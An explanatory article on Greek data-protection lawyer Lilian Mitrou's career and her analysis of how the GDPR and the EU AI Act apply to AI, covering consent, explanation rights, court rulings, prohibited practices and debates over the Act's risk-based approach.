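# Lilian Mitrou on the EU AI Act, fundamental rights and the risk-based approach

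## Who is Lilian Mitrou, and what are the GDPR and the AI Act?

Lilian Mitrou (in Greek, Λίλιαν Μήτρου) is a Greek lawyer and professor of data protection law who has written on artificial intelligence since 2018. Most of that writing concerns two European laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the processing of personal data in the European Union since 2018. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on AI systems and models. It takes a risk-based approach, meaning that legal duties increase with the harm a use of AI could do. Mitrou often asks how far such laws protect fundamental rights, which are the rights in the EU Charter, including privacy, data protection, non-discrimination and an effective remedy.

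### Career

Mitrou studied law in Athens and took a doctorate in data protection at the University of Frankfurt under Spiros Simitis, one of the founders of data protection law in Germany. According to *Lilian Mitrou*, her profile page at the Greek AI research unit Archimedes, she now teaches data protection and information law in the Department of Information and Communication Systems Engineering at the University of the Aegean. She also edits a Greek journal on technology and communication law and is president of the Institute for Privacy Law, Data Protection and Technology, which the European Public Law Organization founded.

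Mitrou has spent much of her career in public office. From 1996 to 2004 she advised the Greek prime minister Kostas Simitis, her supervisor's brother, on the information society, public administration and independent authorities. From 1999 to 2003 she sat on the Hellenic Data Protection Authority, which enforces data protection law in Greece. She later helped negotiate the GDPR, the law whose ability to cope with AI she examines. She led the Greek delegation in DAPIX, the EU Council working group where member states negotiated the law, and chaired the whole group during Greece's Council presidency in 2014.

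She also served on Greece's National Council for Radio and Television, the broadcasting regulator. Delphi Economic Forum's *Lilian Mitrou* gives November 2016 as the start of her service and Archimedes gives 2023 as its end, but WIRED Greece's *Πώς τα bots και τα deepfakes διαβρώνουν τη δημοκρατία* ("How bots and deepfakes erode democracy", 2026) mentions a five-year term. In the WIRED interview, Mitrou recalled a case from the council in which a news outlet used a fake video as evidence for a report. She thought the outlet had missed the forgery because it was racing its competitors.

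Another profile, *Lilian Mitrou* from the Greek foreign-policy institute ELIAMEP, also lists her as a senior policy advisor there. The *Composition* page of the National Commission for Bioethics and Technoethics, a thirteen-member state advisory body, lists her as vice-chair. This is her newest post, dating from 15 May 2026, when the Minister of State set the commission's present membership.

### Main texts on AI

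The earliest of the main texts is Mitrou's *Data Protection, Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Services* (2019), a 90-page report in English in which she asks whether the GDPR is "artificial intelligence-proof". The title page is dated April 2019, but Mitrou gave the date of writing as 31 December 2018 when she posted the report to the research repository SSRN. Microsoft also hosts a copy. The European Commission did not propose the AI Act until April 2021, so when Mitrou wrote the report, the GDPR was the main EU law that could apply to an AI system handling personal data.

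In 2021, Mitrou published a book chapter with A. Vorras on algorithmic transparency and a possible right to "functional explainability". Mitrou also wrote a book in Greek for a wider readership, *Μπορεί ο αλγόριθμος...* ("Can the algorithm..."). Its full title, as listed on Goodreads, is a question about whether an algorithm can be ethical, fair and transparent, and whether it can act as judge and administrator. In the description on the shopping site Skroutz, the publisher stresses that such systems are opaque and that their developers and operators have much more power than the people who live with the results. Mitrou has also spoken on AI and data protection at the Delphi Economic Forum, and gave an interview on AI to a news agency in 2024.

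Her fullest treatment is Μήτρου, Ασσαέλ and colleagues (2026), *[Πώς] μπορεί η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη να είναι ηθική και σύννομη;* ("[How] can artificial intelligence be ethical and lawful?"), a Greek study of July 2026 that she coordinated for the research organisation diaNEOsis. It has fifteen authors and twelve chapters, and takes account of information up to 30 June 2026. According to the notes that open each chapter, Mitrou wrote the sections on what AI is and what risks it brings, nearly all of the chapter on ethical frameworks, and most of the chapter on European law. The executive summary is a joint text. Two of her co-authors, the sociologist Charalambos Tsekeris and the philosopher Stavroula Tsinorema, sit with her on the bioethics commission, which Tsekeris chairs.

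### The GDPR

The GDPR applies to the processing of personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person. A customer's name is personal data, and so is a credit score that a computer has predicted for them. The main duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf. If a bank scores loan applicants on rented servers, the bank is the controller and the server company is a processor.

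Article 5 of the GDPR sets out its principles. Processing must be lawful, fair and transparent. Controllers may collect data only for specified purposes, and only as much as those purposes require. They must keep the data accurate and secure, and may not keep it longer than necessary. They must also be able to prove that they comply, a requirement known as accountability. Individuals can ask to see their data, have errors corrected, demand erasure in some circumstances and object to certain uses. They also have a qualified right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. An independent authority in each member state hears complaints and can impose fines. For the most serious violations, these can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

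These rules apply whether or not the controller uses AI. But AI developers often want very large datasets and do not always know in advance what a model will be useful for, which is hard to reconcile with the principles of limited purposes and minimal data. *AI Meets the GDPR* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume, identifies tensions between AI and both principles, as well as with lawfulness, transparency and accountability.

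### The AI Act

The AI Act starts from the AI system rather than the data. Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Mitrou notes in her part of Μήτρου and colleagues that the EU's legislators deliberately kept this definition close to that of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

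She singles out three elements of the Act's definition of AI. Autonomy means that the system can operate without constant or direct human intervention, so a system with a human supervisor can still meet the definition. Adaptiveness means that its behaviour can change with use, though the word "may" in the Act makes this optional. Inference separates AI from older automation, in which a programmer writes the rules in advance. It also connects the AI Act to data protection, because a system that finds patterns in data can reveal or generate new personal information about people. On this danger, Mitrou cites the European Parliamentary Research Service's *The impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on artificial intelligence* (2020).

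The definition covers much more than the chatbots that many people now equate with AI. Mitrou thinks that equating the two clouds the discussion of other uses, such as diagnosis and forecasting. She adds that this view is also going out of date as developers build agents, which are systems that break a goal into smaller tasks, choose tools and change their plans when they meet obstacles.

Most duties under the Act fall on two groups, providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority in a professional setting. For example, a software company that sells a program for sorting job applications is a provider, and an employer that uses the program is a deployer. A company outside the EU comes under the Act if it puts a system on the EU market or if people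 in the EU use its system's output. In the executive summary, Mitrou and colleagues wonder whether the EU can impose its law when other powers regulate so differently.

What providers and deployers must do depends on the level of risk, which people usually divide into four:

| Level | What the Act requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | A ban | Social scoring: rating people on their behaviour or character and then treating them unjustifiably badly |
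| High risk | Extensive duties for providers and deployers | Software that ranks job applicants |
| Limited risk | Transparency | A chatbot, whose users must know that they are dealing with a machine |
| Minimal risk | No specific duties for the system | A spam filter |

The Act itself uses the term "high-risk". The labels for the two lower levels come from the European Commission's explanations of the law, and minimal risk covers whatever remains. Μήτρου and colleagues explain that the risk level depends on the consequences of a use, not on the technical method. The same kind of text classifier could sort junk mail or rank job applicants, and the law would treat the two uses differently.

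For a high-risk system, the provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, control data quality, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. The deployer must follow the instructions and assign competent people to that oversight. Article 27 also requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before first use. The transparency rules also cover deepfakes, which deployers must generally disclose as artificial. The Digital Omnibus, a simplification package the Commission proposed in November 2025, has since changed parts of the Act. Its AI amendments have been in force since July 2026.

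The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models. Mitrou recounts that legislators added them late in the negotiations because large language models had spread unexpectedly fast. General-purpose models are trained on large amounts of data, can perform a wide range of tasks and can form part of many products. The Act's four risk levels suit them poorly, since the same model may be used in a spam filter or a recruitment tool. Providers must therefore document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties, including testing the models, reducing risks and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

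### Why ethics guidelines cannot replace law

In 2019, before the EU had a law on AI, the Commission-appointed High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The group held that AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and named four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. From these it derived seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy, non-discrimination and accountability. It also called for an assessment of a system's effects on fundamental rights before the system is developed. According to Mitrou, the guidelines became the main basis of the Commission's proposal for the AI Act.

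Mitrou sees a role for ethical principles in shaping technical design and in helping legislators decide what a future law should contain. Citing the computer scientist Sara Baase, she writes that they also fill the gap between when a technology creates new problems and when reasonable legislation arrives.

She objects to using ethics as a substitute for legislation. The people who draft ethical codes are often close to the technology, and the codes can delay binding rules or narrow them. Critics speak of "ethics washing" when a company advertises its principles but makes no real change to its systems, and of "ethics shopping" when it picks the principles that suit its business. Mitrou and her colleagues argue that even a sincere code lacks two things that a law has.

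One is democratic legitimacy. When rights and interests conflict, somebody has to decide which takes priority. If the police want to use face recognition in a public square, for example, security may conflict with privacy, and neither the manufacturer nor a panel of experts has a mandate to settle that for everyone else. Mitrou thinks national and European legislators should make such decisions. She regards the influence of dominant states and companies as the critical weakness of many self-regulatory schemes.

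The other is enforcement, since a code of ethics usually comes with no authority that can inspect a company and punish a breach, whereas the GDPR has had such authorities from the start. Another reason, given in the executive summary, is that ethical frameworks are inevitably general. A principle of fairness, for example, does not specify which checks an employer should make before letting software reject an applicant.

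Mitrou adopts a classification of AI risks by the legal scholars Matthew Tokson and Yonathan Arbel, who distinguish deliberate misuse by people, accidents that can spread through connected systems, and loss of control over systems that pursue their own goals. Only the first kind requires anyone to mean harm, so good intentions would not be enough to prevent the others. For the same reason, she thinks it unsuitable to let innovation proceed and wait for proof of damage, at least with technologies that can act autonomously and very quickly, and that may offer no "undo button".

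This leaves some room for self-regulation. Mitrou is open to co-regulation, in which the state sets the substantive and procedural safeguards and industry writes rules within them. She also considers an ethical commitment useful, perhaps even necessary, once a law is in place. Tsinorema, who wrote the study's section on ethics and law, argues more strongly for such a commitment. She says the law can separate lawful choices from unlawful ones but can't be used to decide which lawful choice is better.

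## Can the GDPR govern AI, and what does the AI Act add to it?

In 2018 Microsoft commissioned Mitrou's report on whether the GDPR can cope with AI. She states in a note that the views are her own and not necessarily the company's. Microsoft had a stake in the subject because it sells "cognitive services", ready-made tools that let developers add abilities such as speech or face recognition to their programs. Several of the report's examples come from Microsoft products.

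The GDPR contains no rules specific to AI. Mitrou attributes this to a deliberate policy of technological neutrality. Legislators regulated the effects of data processing on people, whatever technique the controller uses, so that the law would not go out of date with each invention. She warns that terms broad enough to cover future technology can be vague, and that if authorities interpret them differently, nobody can be sure what the law requires.

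### Which data the GDPR covers

According to Mitrou, the GDPR applies both when a developer builds an AI system with personal data and when someone uses the system to analyse people or make decisions about them. A company that trains a model on old loan files must comply, and so must the bank that later runs the model on a new applicant. A person who uses an AI app for purely private purposes is exempt, but the company that supplies the app is not.

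The GDPR therefore applies only if the data are personal. Mitrou thinks the definition is flexible enough for AI because it depends on whether someone is identifiable. Data can be personal even if a company does not know the person's name, as long as it can single them out, for instance through an identifier in their web browser. The test covers every means of identification that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, so data can become personal as technology improves. She cites advice from EU data protection authorities that a company planning to keep data for ten years should consider whether identification might become possible in the ninth year.

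AI complicates the definition of personal data by inferring new information about people. In one of the report's examples, the place where a self-driving car is parked overnight suggests that its user is wealthy, which suggests where they shop. Mitrou accepts that such predictions can themselves be personal data, so the GDPR can cover a prediction about an identifiable person even if the inputs looked trivial. It does not cover statistics about groups, provided that nobody uses them to make decisions about a particular individual.

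The GDPR's stricter rules for sensitive data, which cover "special categories" such as health, ethnic origin and religion, are harder to apply to AI. A system that groups people by postcode, social media activity and shopping habits might produce a group whose members all share an ethnic origin, even without data on ethnicity. Mitrou cites the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, who thinks big data may undermine the distinction between sensitive and ordinary data. She also cites Nadezhda Purtova's warning that almost anything, even data about the weather or waste water, could plausibly count as personal data. Mitrou expects AI to change the notion of identifiability further, but does not propose another definition.

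She returned to inference in her chapter on fundamental rights in Μήτρου and colleagues. She writes that AI can infer things such as sexual orientation, a predisposition to illness and financial difficulties from harmless data, sometimes before the person knows about them. An employer might dismiss someone, or a bank refuse them a loan, because of such an inference. She connects this loss of privacy with a loss of autonomy, because people who no longer control information about themselves are easier to track and manipulate.

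### Consent, purpose and data minimisation

Even where the GDPR clearly applies, machine learning makes some of its principles hard to follow. A controller needs a legal ground for processing personal data. Consent is one of six, and it must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. A pre-ticked box does not count as consent, and people who post about themselves on social media do not thereby agree to any further use of what they wrote.

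Mitrou doubts that consent to machine learning can be properly informed. Developers often cannot predict which correlations a model will find, so they cannot tell people what they are agreeing to. Much of the data comes from observing people, who may never do anything that amounts to a clear act of consent. Few people read privacy notices. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data processing by EU institutions, has questioned the fairness of online terms that would take an average of 25 days a year to read.

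People may also withdraw their consent after a model has learned from their data. The report describes technical remedies: the developer can isolate or delete what the model learned from those data, or retrain it without them. Withdrawals can also skew the dataset, which is a greater danger for a start-up with few users than for a large company.

Some of the scholars Mitrou cites would abandon the consent model, while another calls it the last stronghold of people's privacy in making decisions. She leaves the dispute open but expects many organisations to rely instead on their "legitimate interests". This legal ground allows processing without consent if it is necessary for a legitimate aim and the individual's interests and rights do not outweigh that aim. The controller must weigh the two and be able to defend its assessment. It cannot use this ground merely because the data might prove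 interesting, or if a less intrusive method would work. In a 2024 opinion on AI models, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, accepted that legitimate interests can justify training a model, but required each case to be assessed individually.

Under the principle of purpose limitation, controllers may not reuse data for purposes incompatible with the original ones. For example, Mitrou writes that a company may not later analyse voice recordings from assistants such as Siri and Alexa for biometric findings. Because machine learning benefits from reusing data in unexpected ways, she writes that the principle seems "at odds with AI processing capabilities".

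She does not conclude that it forbids such reuse altogether. A controller has to consider how closely the new purpose relates to the old one, what people would reasonably expect, how sensitive the data are, what the consequences might be and what safeguards exist. If the purposes are incompatible, the controller needs a new legal ground, such as fresh consent. The GDPR allows more leeway for scientific research, which can include privately funded technological development. This could give AI companies considerable scope to reuse data, but Mitrou cites the Norwegian data protection authority's observation that many models continue to learn from data while in use, which makes it hard to say where research stops and ordinary use begins.

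Mitrou describes data minimisation, the principle of using only as much data as the purpose requires, as "almost by definition" opposed to systems that depend on collecting as much as possible. A large dataset can still comply if the purpose requires it. The principle rules out keeping data in reserve in case they become useful, which seems to have been common. In a survey she cites of businesses in Britain, France and Germany, 72% said they had gathered data they never used. The Norwegian authority suggests that developers begin with a limited amount of training data and monitor the model's accuracy as they add more. Mitrou adds that minimisation might even require a controller to do without AI, if the controller could achieve the same aim less invasively.

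### Transparency

The GDPR's transparency rules require controllers that make fully automated decisions to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved". Machine learning makes this difficult because, as the French data protection authority has warned, even designers are losing the ability to understand the logic behind their systems' results.

Mitrou lists further obstacles to transparency. Companies may want to protect trade secrets, and tax cheats could change their behaviour if they learned which items on a return arouse suspicion. Experts also disagree on how far AI decisions can be explained. Chris Reed, a specialist in technology law, thinks decisions made by a neural network are difficult and perhaps impossible to explain, whereas Paul Nemitz, a European Commission official, rejects such claims and points to research on making AI interpretable. Mitrou judges an explanation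 by whether the person affected can understand it, so she thinks a non-technical description of how the system reaches decisions is likely to be more meaningful than its code. She does not accept that these obstacles override the demand for transparency.

Her later work is more cautious about what can be achieved. In Μήτρου and colleagues, she writes that the first and least disputed step in public administration is to tell people that an authority uses an AI system. She cannot say this is enough to open the "black box", and thinks it almost impossible for a human to reconstruct the complex workings of a machine-learning algorithm.

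### Automated decisions and the right to explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a qualified right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the basis is contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data.

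Mitrou adopts the Norwegian authority's strict view that a decision is "solely" automated unless an employee assesses the data independently and has the authority to re-examine the computer's recommendation. A company therefore can't avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. She also reports doubts that anyone could meaningfully review a process built on opaque models and other companies' data. She considers the right "quite narrow" because it does not cover preparatory work such as drawing up the criteria for a profile.

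Lawyers disagreed about whether people could also demand an explanation of a particular decision. Recital 71 of the GDPR mentions such an explanation, but recitals only help interpret a law and are not binding themselves. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in 2016 of a "right to explanation". In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that the binding articles gave people only a right to general information about how a system works. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubted that a right to explanation would be the remedy people needed.

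Mitrou sides with those who believe that the right to an explanation exists. She treats it as a specific form of the right to information, and writes that controllers must explain a decision well enough for people to understand the result and exercise their rights. Her legal argument is weakened by her failure to answer the objection that Recital 71 is not binding. Her practical argument, that a controller can explain why it reached a decision without opening the black box, is stronger. The controller could disclose the part humans played, the quality of the training data, the variables in the model and its margin of error. She also sets out the industry's objections, including that the right makes it impractical to use unsupervised models, which learn from unlabelled data and may make decisions that are impossible to trace.

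The EU Court of Justice has since ruled on both issues. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The agency argued that it had only supplied the score and the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise people could not find out how they were scored, because the lender would not know and the agency would not have to tell them. The court also read Article 22 as a general prohibition, which protects people even if they do not invoke it. The ruling extends Article 22 to a step that might have seemed preparatory, although scoring an individual still differs from Mitrou's example of setting general criteria.

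*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that, under the right of access in Article 15, the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, but telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims trade secrecy, it must show the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests. The judgment comes close to Mitrou's position in 2019, but it rests on Article 15, which is a firmer legal basis than a recital.

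### Mitrou's answer

Mitrou concludes that the GDPR "will apply to AI when personal data is processed" and that it contains "the elements to face the technological transformations". She concedes that regulation will always lag behind technology, but she thinks that constantly rewriting the law would create a vicious circle, because the technology would change again during the negotiations. She relies in particular on the data protection impact assessment and on data protection by design, the duty in Article 25 to build the GDPR's principles into a system from the outset.

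Mitrou's answer is a qualified yes. The GDPR applies to AI and can adapt to it, but this does not resolve the conflicts with purpose limitation and minimisation that she describes earlier in the report. Her two tools leave controllers to resolve those conflicts for each system. They also do little to constrain a company that makes AI software but does not itself process personal data with it, because the duty of data protection by design falls on controllers.

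### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act puts duties directly on the companies that develop AI systems. It also covers systems that may not use personal data, such as those that help run an electricity grid. Article 2 of the Act leaves EU data protection law, including the GDPR, in force, so the same system can fall under both laws, and complying with one does not prove compliance with the other. For example, a recruitment program could meet every technical requirement of the AI Act while its user had no legal ground for processing the applicants' data.

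Suppose a software company trains such a program on old job applications and sells it to an employer. Under the AI Act, the company is a provider and the employer is a deployer. Under the GDPR, the company is normally the controller for the training data, and the employer is the controller for new applicants' data. If the company also runs the program on the employer's behalf, it is also the employer's processor.

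The two laws also protect applicants differently. The GDPR gives them rights against the employer, for instance to see their data or contest a fully automated rejection. The AI Act protects them mainly through the duties of providers and deployers, though it also contains some individual rights. For most kinds of high-risk system, Article 86 lets people ask the deployer to explain the system's role in a decision that seriously affects them. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this also covers decisions that a human made with the system's help. The Digital Omnibus has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, so applicants must for now rely mainly on the GDPR.

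The two laws overlap when a developer uses sensitive data to look for bias. A developer may need to know people's ethnic origin, for example, to check whether a recruitment program treats ethnic groups unequally. Article 9 of the GDPR generally prohibits processing such data. Article 4a of the AI Act, added by the Digital Omnibus, makes an exception where the processing is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. The developer must also limit access to the data, keep them from third parties, delete them once it has corrected the bias and record why it needed them. The original Act allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems. The amendment also allows it, under conditions, for deployers and for other AI systems and models. The rest of the GDPR continues to apply, so the developer still needs one of its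 six legal grounds for processing.

Mitrou has written little about how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together since the Commission proposed the Act in 2021. In Μήτρου and colleagues, she observes that the Act grew out of product safety law but is also meant to protect rights and uphold rules such as those on data protection. She thinks this dual character is understandable but makes a complex law harder to follow and apply. She adds that a right to explanation or human intervention can serve several fundamental rights at once, including data protection, an effective remedy and good administration. On this view, it makes sense for both laws to include such a right.

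### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The Digital Omnibus package would also amend the GDPR. Information would not count as personal data for an organisation that has no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if another organisation could identify them. The proposal would confirm that legitimate interests can be a ground for developing and operating AI, and would allow some sensitive data that remain in training datasets despite efforts to keep them out. It would also clarify that a company may consider an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Unlike the AI Act amendments, these changes are still only a proposal, and the existing GDPR rules apply until the European Parliament and the Council agree on a text.

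Mitrou discusses these amendments as a package, not individually. In Μήτρου and colleagues, she asks whether simplification would alter the core of individual rights. In a note on the GDPR debate, she points to a forthcoming article by ten authors, "If it ain't broke, don't fix it?", whose title she calls eloquent.

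## Is risk the right basis for regulating AI?

Mitrou supports the AI Act's risk-based approach, though she describes it more than she defends it against alternatives. In her part of Μήτρου and colleagues, she calls the EU's choice "measured" (λελογισμένη). She says the level of risk depends on the consequences for health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy, the rule of law and the environment. She thinks it is hard to balance technological development against ethical and legal principles, but sees the attempt as the EU's distinctive contribution.

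Mitrou's main reservation about the design is that it combines product safety law with the protection of rights. Product safety law makes manufacturers show that a product meets certain requirements before they sell it. This works for lifts, because faulty brakes are dangerous in any building. It works less well for discrimination, because a recruitment program may treat men and women equally at one company and unequally at another that attracts different applicants. Mitrou gives no such example, but it helps explain her reservation.

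### Prohibited practices

Mitrou describes the bans in Article 5 as the legislators' "red lines". The Act originally contained eight, which have applied since February 2025:

| Practice | What the Act bans |
|---|---|
| Manipulation | Using subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm |
| Exploiting vulnerability | Distorting behaviour in similarly harmful ways by exploiting someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation |
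| Social scoring | Rating people on their behaviour or character, where this leads to unjustified, disproportionate or unrelated bad treatment |
| Crime prediction | Predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of them or their personality traits |
| Face scraping | Collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV to build face recognition databases |
| Emotion recognition | Inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
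| Biometric categorisation | Using biometric data to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation |
| Live biometric identification | Identifying people remotely in public places for law enforcement, with exceptions |

In their executive summary, Μήτρου and colleagues connect two of these bans, on crime prediction and social scoring, with human dignity. They write that the most serious dangers of profiling arise when it is used to predict and prevent behaviour. Someone the police target because of a profile may have done nothing wrong.

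Most of the bans have conditions, so they are less absolute than the phrase "red lines" suggests. Article 5 allows a manipulative system if it is unlikely to cause significant harm. The police may use live face recognition to look for certain victims and missing people, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. Fereniki Panagopoulou, a constitutional lawyer at Panteion University in Athens, described these exceptions as exhaustively listed and narrowly defined. The news agency ANA-MPA interviewed her, Mitrou and four other Greek experts in 2024, shortly before the Council adopted the Act, and the Greek newspaper Παριανός Τύπος republished the interviews.

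### High-risk systems

Mitrou notes that most of the Act's requirements fall on providers of high-risk systems, but she does not set out the test for which systems count as high-risk. Article 6 gives two ways a system can qualify.

One category of high-risk AI covers systems in products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. A system belongs to this category if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and existing law requires an outside body to assess the product.

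The other route is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. It covers only certain uses within each area. In employment, for example, these include recruiting people, allocating tasks according to their behaviour, and deciding on promotion or dismissal.

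A system on the list falls outside the category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. The exemption covers systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a human has already completed, detect departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human judgement, or do preparatory work. It never covers systems that profile people. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons before selling the system and show them to the authorities on request.

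For example, a system that ranks job applicants falls under Annex III, which lists systems for filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The provider might claim the exemption by arguing that the ranking is only preparatory, since a manager makes the final choice. That argument would fail because the system profiles applicants by evaluating them from their personal data. A program that only converts CVs into a common format could qualify.

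Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider intends, as stated in its instructions and advertising. An employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants changes that purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk, and can therefore take on the provider's duties as well as its own.

### Deepfakes

Mitrou thinks people often overlook the Act's transparency duties. The Act requires disclosure from deployers, and it also requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to make it possible to detect that the content is artificial. In her November 2026 interview with WIRED Greece, she argued that what algorithms promote also matters. She gave the example of Romania's annulled election, in which fake accounts created a mood but recommendation systems made the content visible.

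### Does a fixed list miss dangerous uses?

Panagopoulou objected in 2024 that the Act identifies high-risk systems from a list rather than from principles. She said it is extremely difficult to list in advance every use that could seriously violate people's rights, so some systems now classed as low-risk may be under-regulated.

Vagelis Papakonstantinou makes a similar point in a different section of Μήτρου and colleagues, where he compares AI to a hammer. A risk-based law would ban hammers studded with nails, set conditions for reinforced ones and leave ordinary hammers alone. Such a law gives people immediate practical answers, but legislators must revise it if someone invents a hammer that fits none of the categories. The GDPR is instead a principles-based law, with general rules that apply to everything people do with personal data. Papakonstantinou finds risk-based laws more suitable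 for products and principles-based laws more suitable for behaviour.

The comparison is a little unfair to the AI Act, since Annex III lists uses of AI more than kinds of AI. His central point still holds, because a harmful new use may not be on the list. The Commission can add uses to Annex III without a new law, but only within the eight existing areas and only if they are at least as risky as uses already listed.

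The GDPR and rules against discrimination still apply to systems outside the list, which weakens Panagopoulou's objection where a system handles personal data. She also feared that the Act might displace stronger protection in other EU laws and in national law. The Act leaves the GDPR intact, so her fear is better founded for national law. Member states generally may not add their own restrictions on AI systems unless the Act allows it, although it does let them protect workers more strongly.

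### Can anyone measure a risk to rights?

Ioannis Pitas, a computer scientist at the Aristotle University of Thessaloniki, attacked the concept of risk itself in the ANA-MPA interviews. He said nobody can define risk objectively and measurably, especially without data. He pointed out that the same system can make fake political images or digital art. Companies could therefore challenge any high-risk classification in court, and he thought it would be disastrous if this left the Act inoperative.

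The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, but it rarely requires anyone to calculate that risk to classify a system. Legislators made most of that judgement when they wrote the lists. Pitas's image generator is not high-risk merely because someone could use it for propaganda, whereas a system intended to influence voters is on the list. His objection is stronger against the exemption, where a provider must judge whether a risk is "significant" and whether an influence is "material".

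This also makes it hard to satisfy both Pitas and Panagopoulou. A fixed list gives companies fairly clear answers but leaves gaps. A general test of dangerousness would close some of those gaps but lead to more disputes over what counts as dangerous.

Martin Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu, argues in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the Act pays too little attention to actual risk and so does not live up to its own approach. He criticises its closed categories and the weak evidence behind them. Mitrou's argument against waiting for proof of damage, described earlier, partly answers this criticism, because some rules must come before there is good evidence of harm. But it does not explain why legislators chose the particular uses the Act lists, or how they should correct the list once better evidence exists.

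The legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero and an article in the *UCLA Law Review* raise a different concern, that a focus on risk displaces rights. Companies usually manage risks by reducing them to an acceptable level. But a person whom an algorithm has unlawfully rejected for a job can object that their right has been violated, even if the system rarely makes such mistakes. Treating violations of rights as one risk among several may also encourage companies to trade rights off against cost or convenience.

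Mitrou does not answer this objection directly. She measures risk by its consequences for rights, which still leaves open how much risk to a right is acceptable. The better reply is that regulation need not rest on risk alone. Risk is a reasonable basis for deciding which companies must document and test their systems, but it is a poor way to decide whether someone has been wronged. For that, people need rights they can enforce, which come largely from the GDPR and other laws.

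### Keeping pace with technology

Mitrou told ANA-MPA in 2024 that the Act was undoubtedly the most important, complete and influential regulatory step taken internationally. Her main doubt was whether this law, or any regulation of technology at present, could keep up with developments. The Commission can add to the rules, she said, but legislators designed the basic model for the technology of the time.

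The late addition of rules for general-purpose models supports this doubt to some extent, and AI agents may cause similar difficulties. But an agent that ranks job applicants falls under Annex III, just as older software for the same task does.

### Innovation and digital sovereignty

Pitas also warned that over-regulation would harm technological development in Europe, which already lags behind. He said that the GDPR made it hard for universities to collect data for AI research, and suggested that companies pay citizens who volunteer their data. Giorgos Pappas, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania who welcomed the Act, thought the next decade would show whether it reduced the EU's ability to innovate.

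Mitrou replied that regulation is "a constitutional choice about what country you want to live in" (translated). She accepted that it requires effort and investment from researchers and businesses, but thought it possible to combine innovation with fundamental rights. She noted that the Act exempts research, although any resulting product must comply before it goes on the market. She also expected the size of the European market to give foreign companies a reason to follow the rules.

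She develops the economic side of this argument in Μήτρου and colleagues. She argues that compliance gives organisations a chance to manage AI better, and that trust makes people more willing to accept AI and can give a competitive advantage to companies that invest in ethical systems. She also warns that growth without rules may be short-lived and fragile. These arguments are plausible, but she gives no figures showing that the benefits exceed the costs of compliance. The constitutional argument does not depend on such figures, because a society may decide to protect rights even at an economic loss.

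Michalis Kritikos, another contributor to the study, adds that Europe's digital gap with the United States and China is older than both the GDPR and the AI Act. He attributes it to causes including insufficient investment, an incomplete digital market, many languages and difficulty keeping talented people. This is a good reason not to blame regulation for the whole gap, though new rules could still widen it.

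Limits on AI also have strong public support in Greece. In a 2026 diaNEOsis survey cited in the study, 90.3% of respondents who had heard of AI favoured restrictions on its use, while 8.9% wanted its use left unrestricted. Support was somewhat lower among people who used AI, at 88.5%.

Mitrou links the Act to the EU's aim of digital sovereignty, by which she means the ability to set its own rules, influence others and act independently in digital matters. The EU had hoped to repeat the GDPR's "Brussels effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the EU's power to export its standards unilaterally. But the United States and China have taken different approaches. In January 2025, US President Donald Trump issued an executive order to remove regulatory barriers to American leadership in AI, although many US states have passed their own rules. China has adopted many specific rules, with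 particular emphasis on state security and content control. Mitrou considers this fragmentation a major obstacle to protecting people effectively, because it is easier for AI to cross borders than for law to do so.

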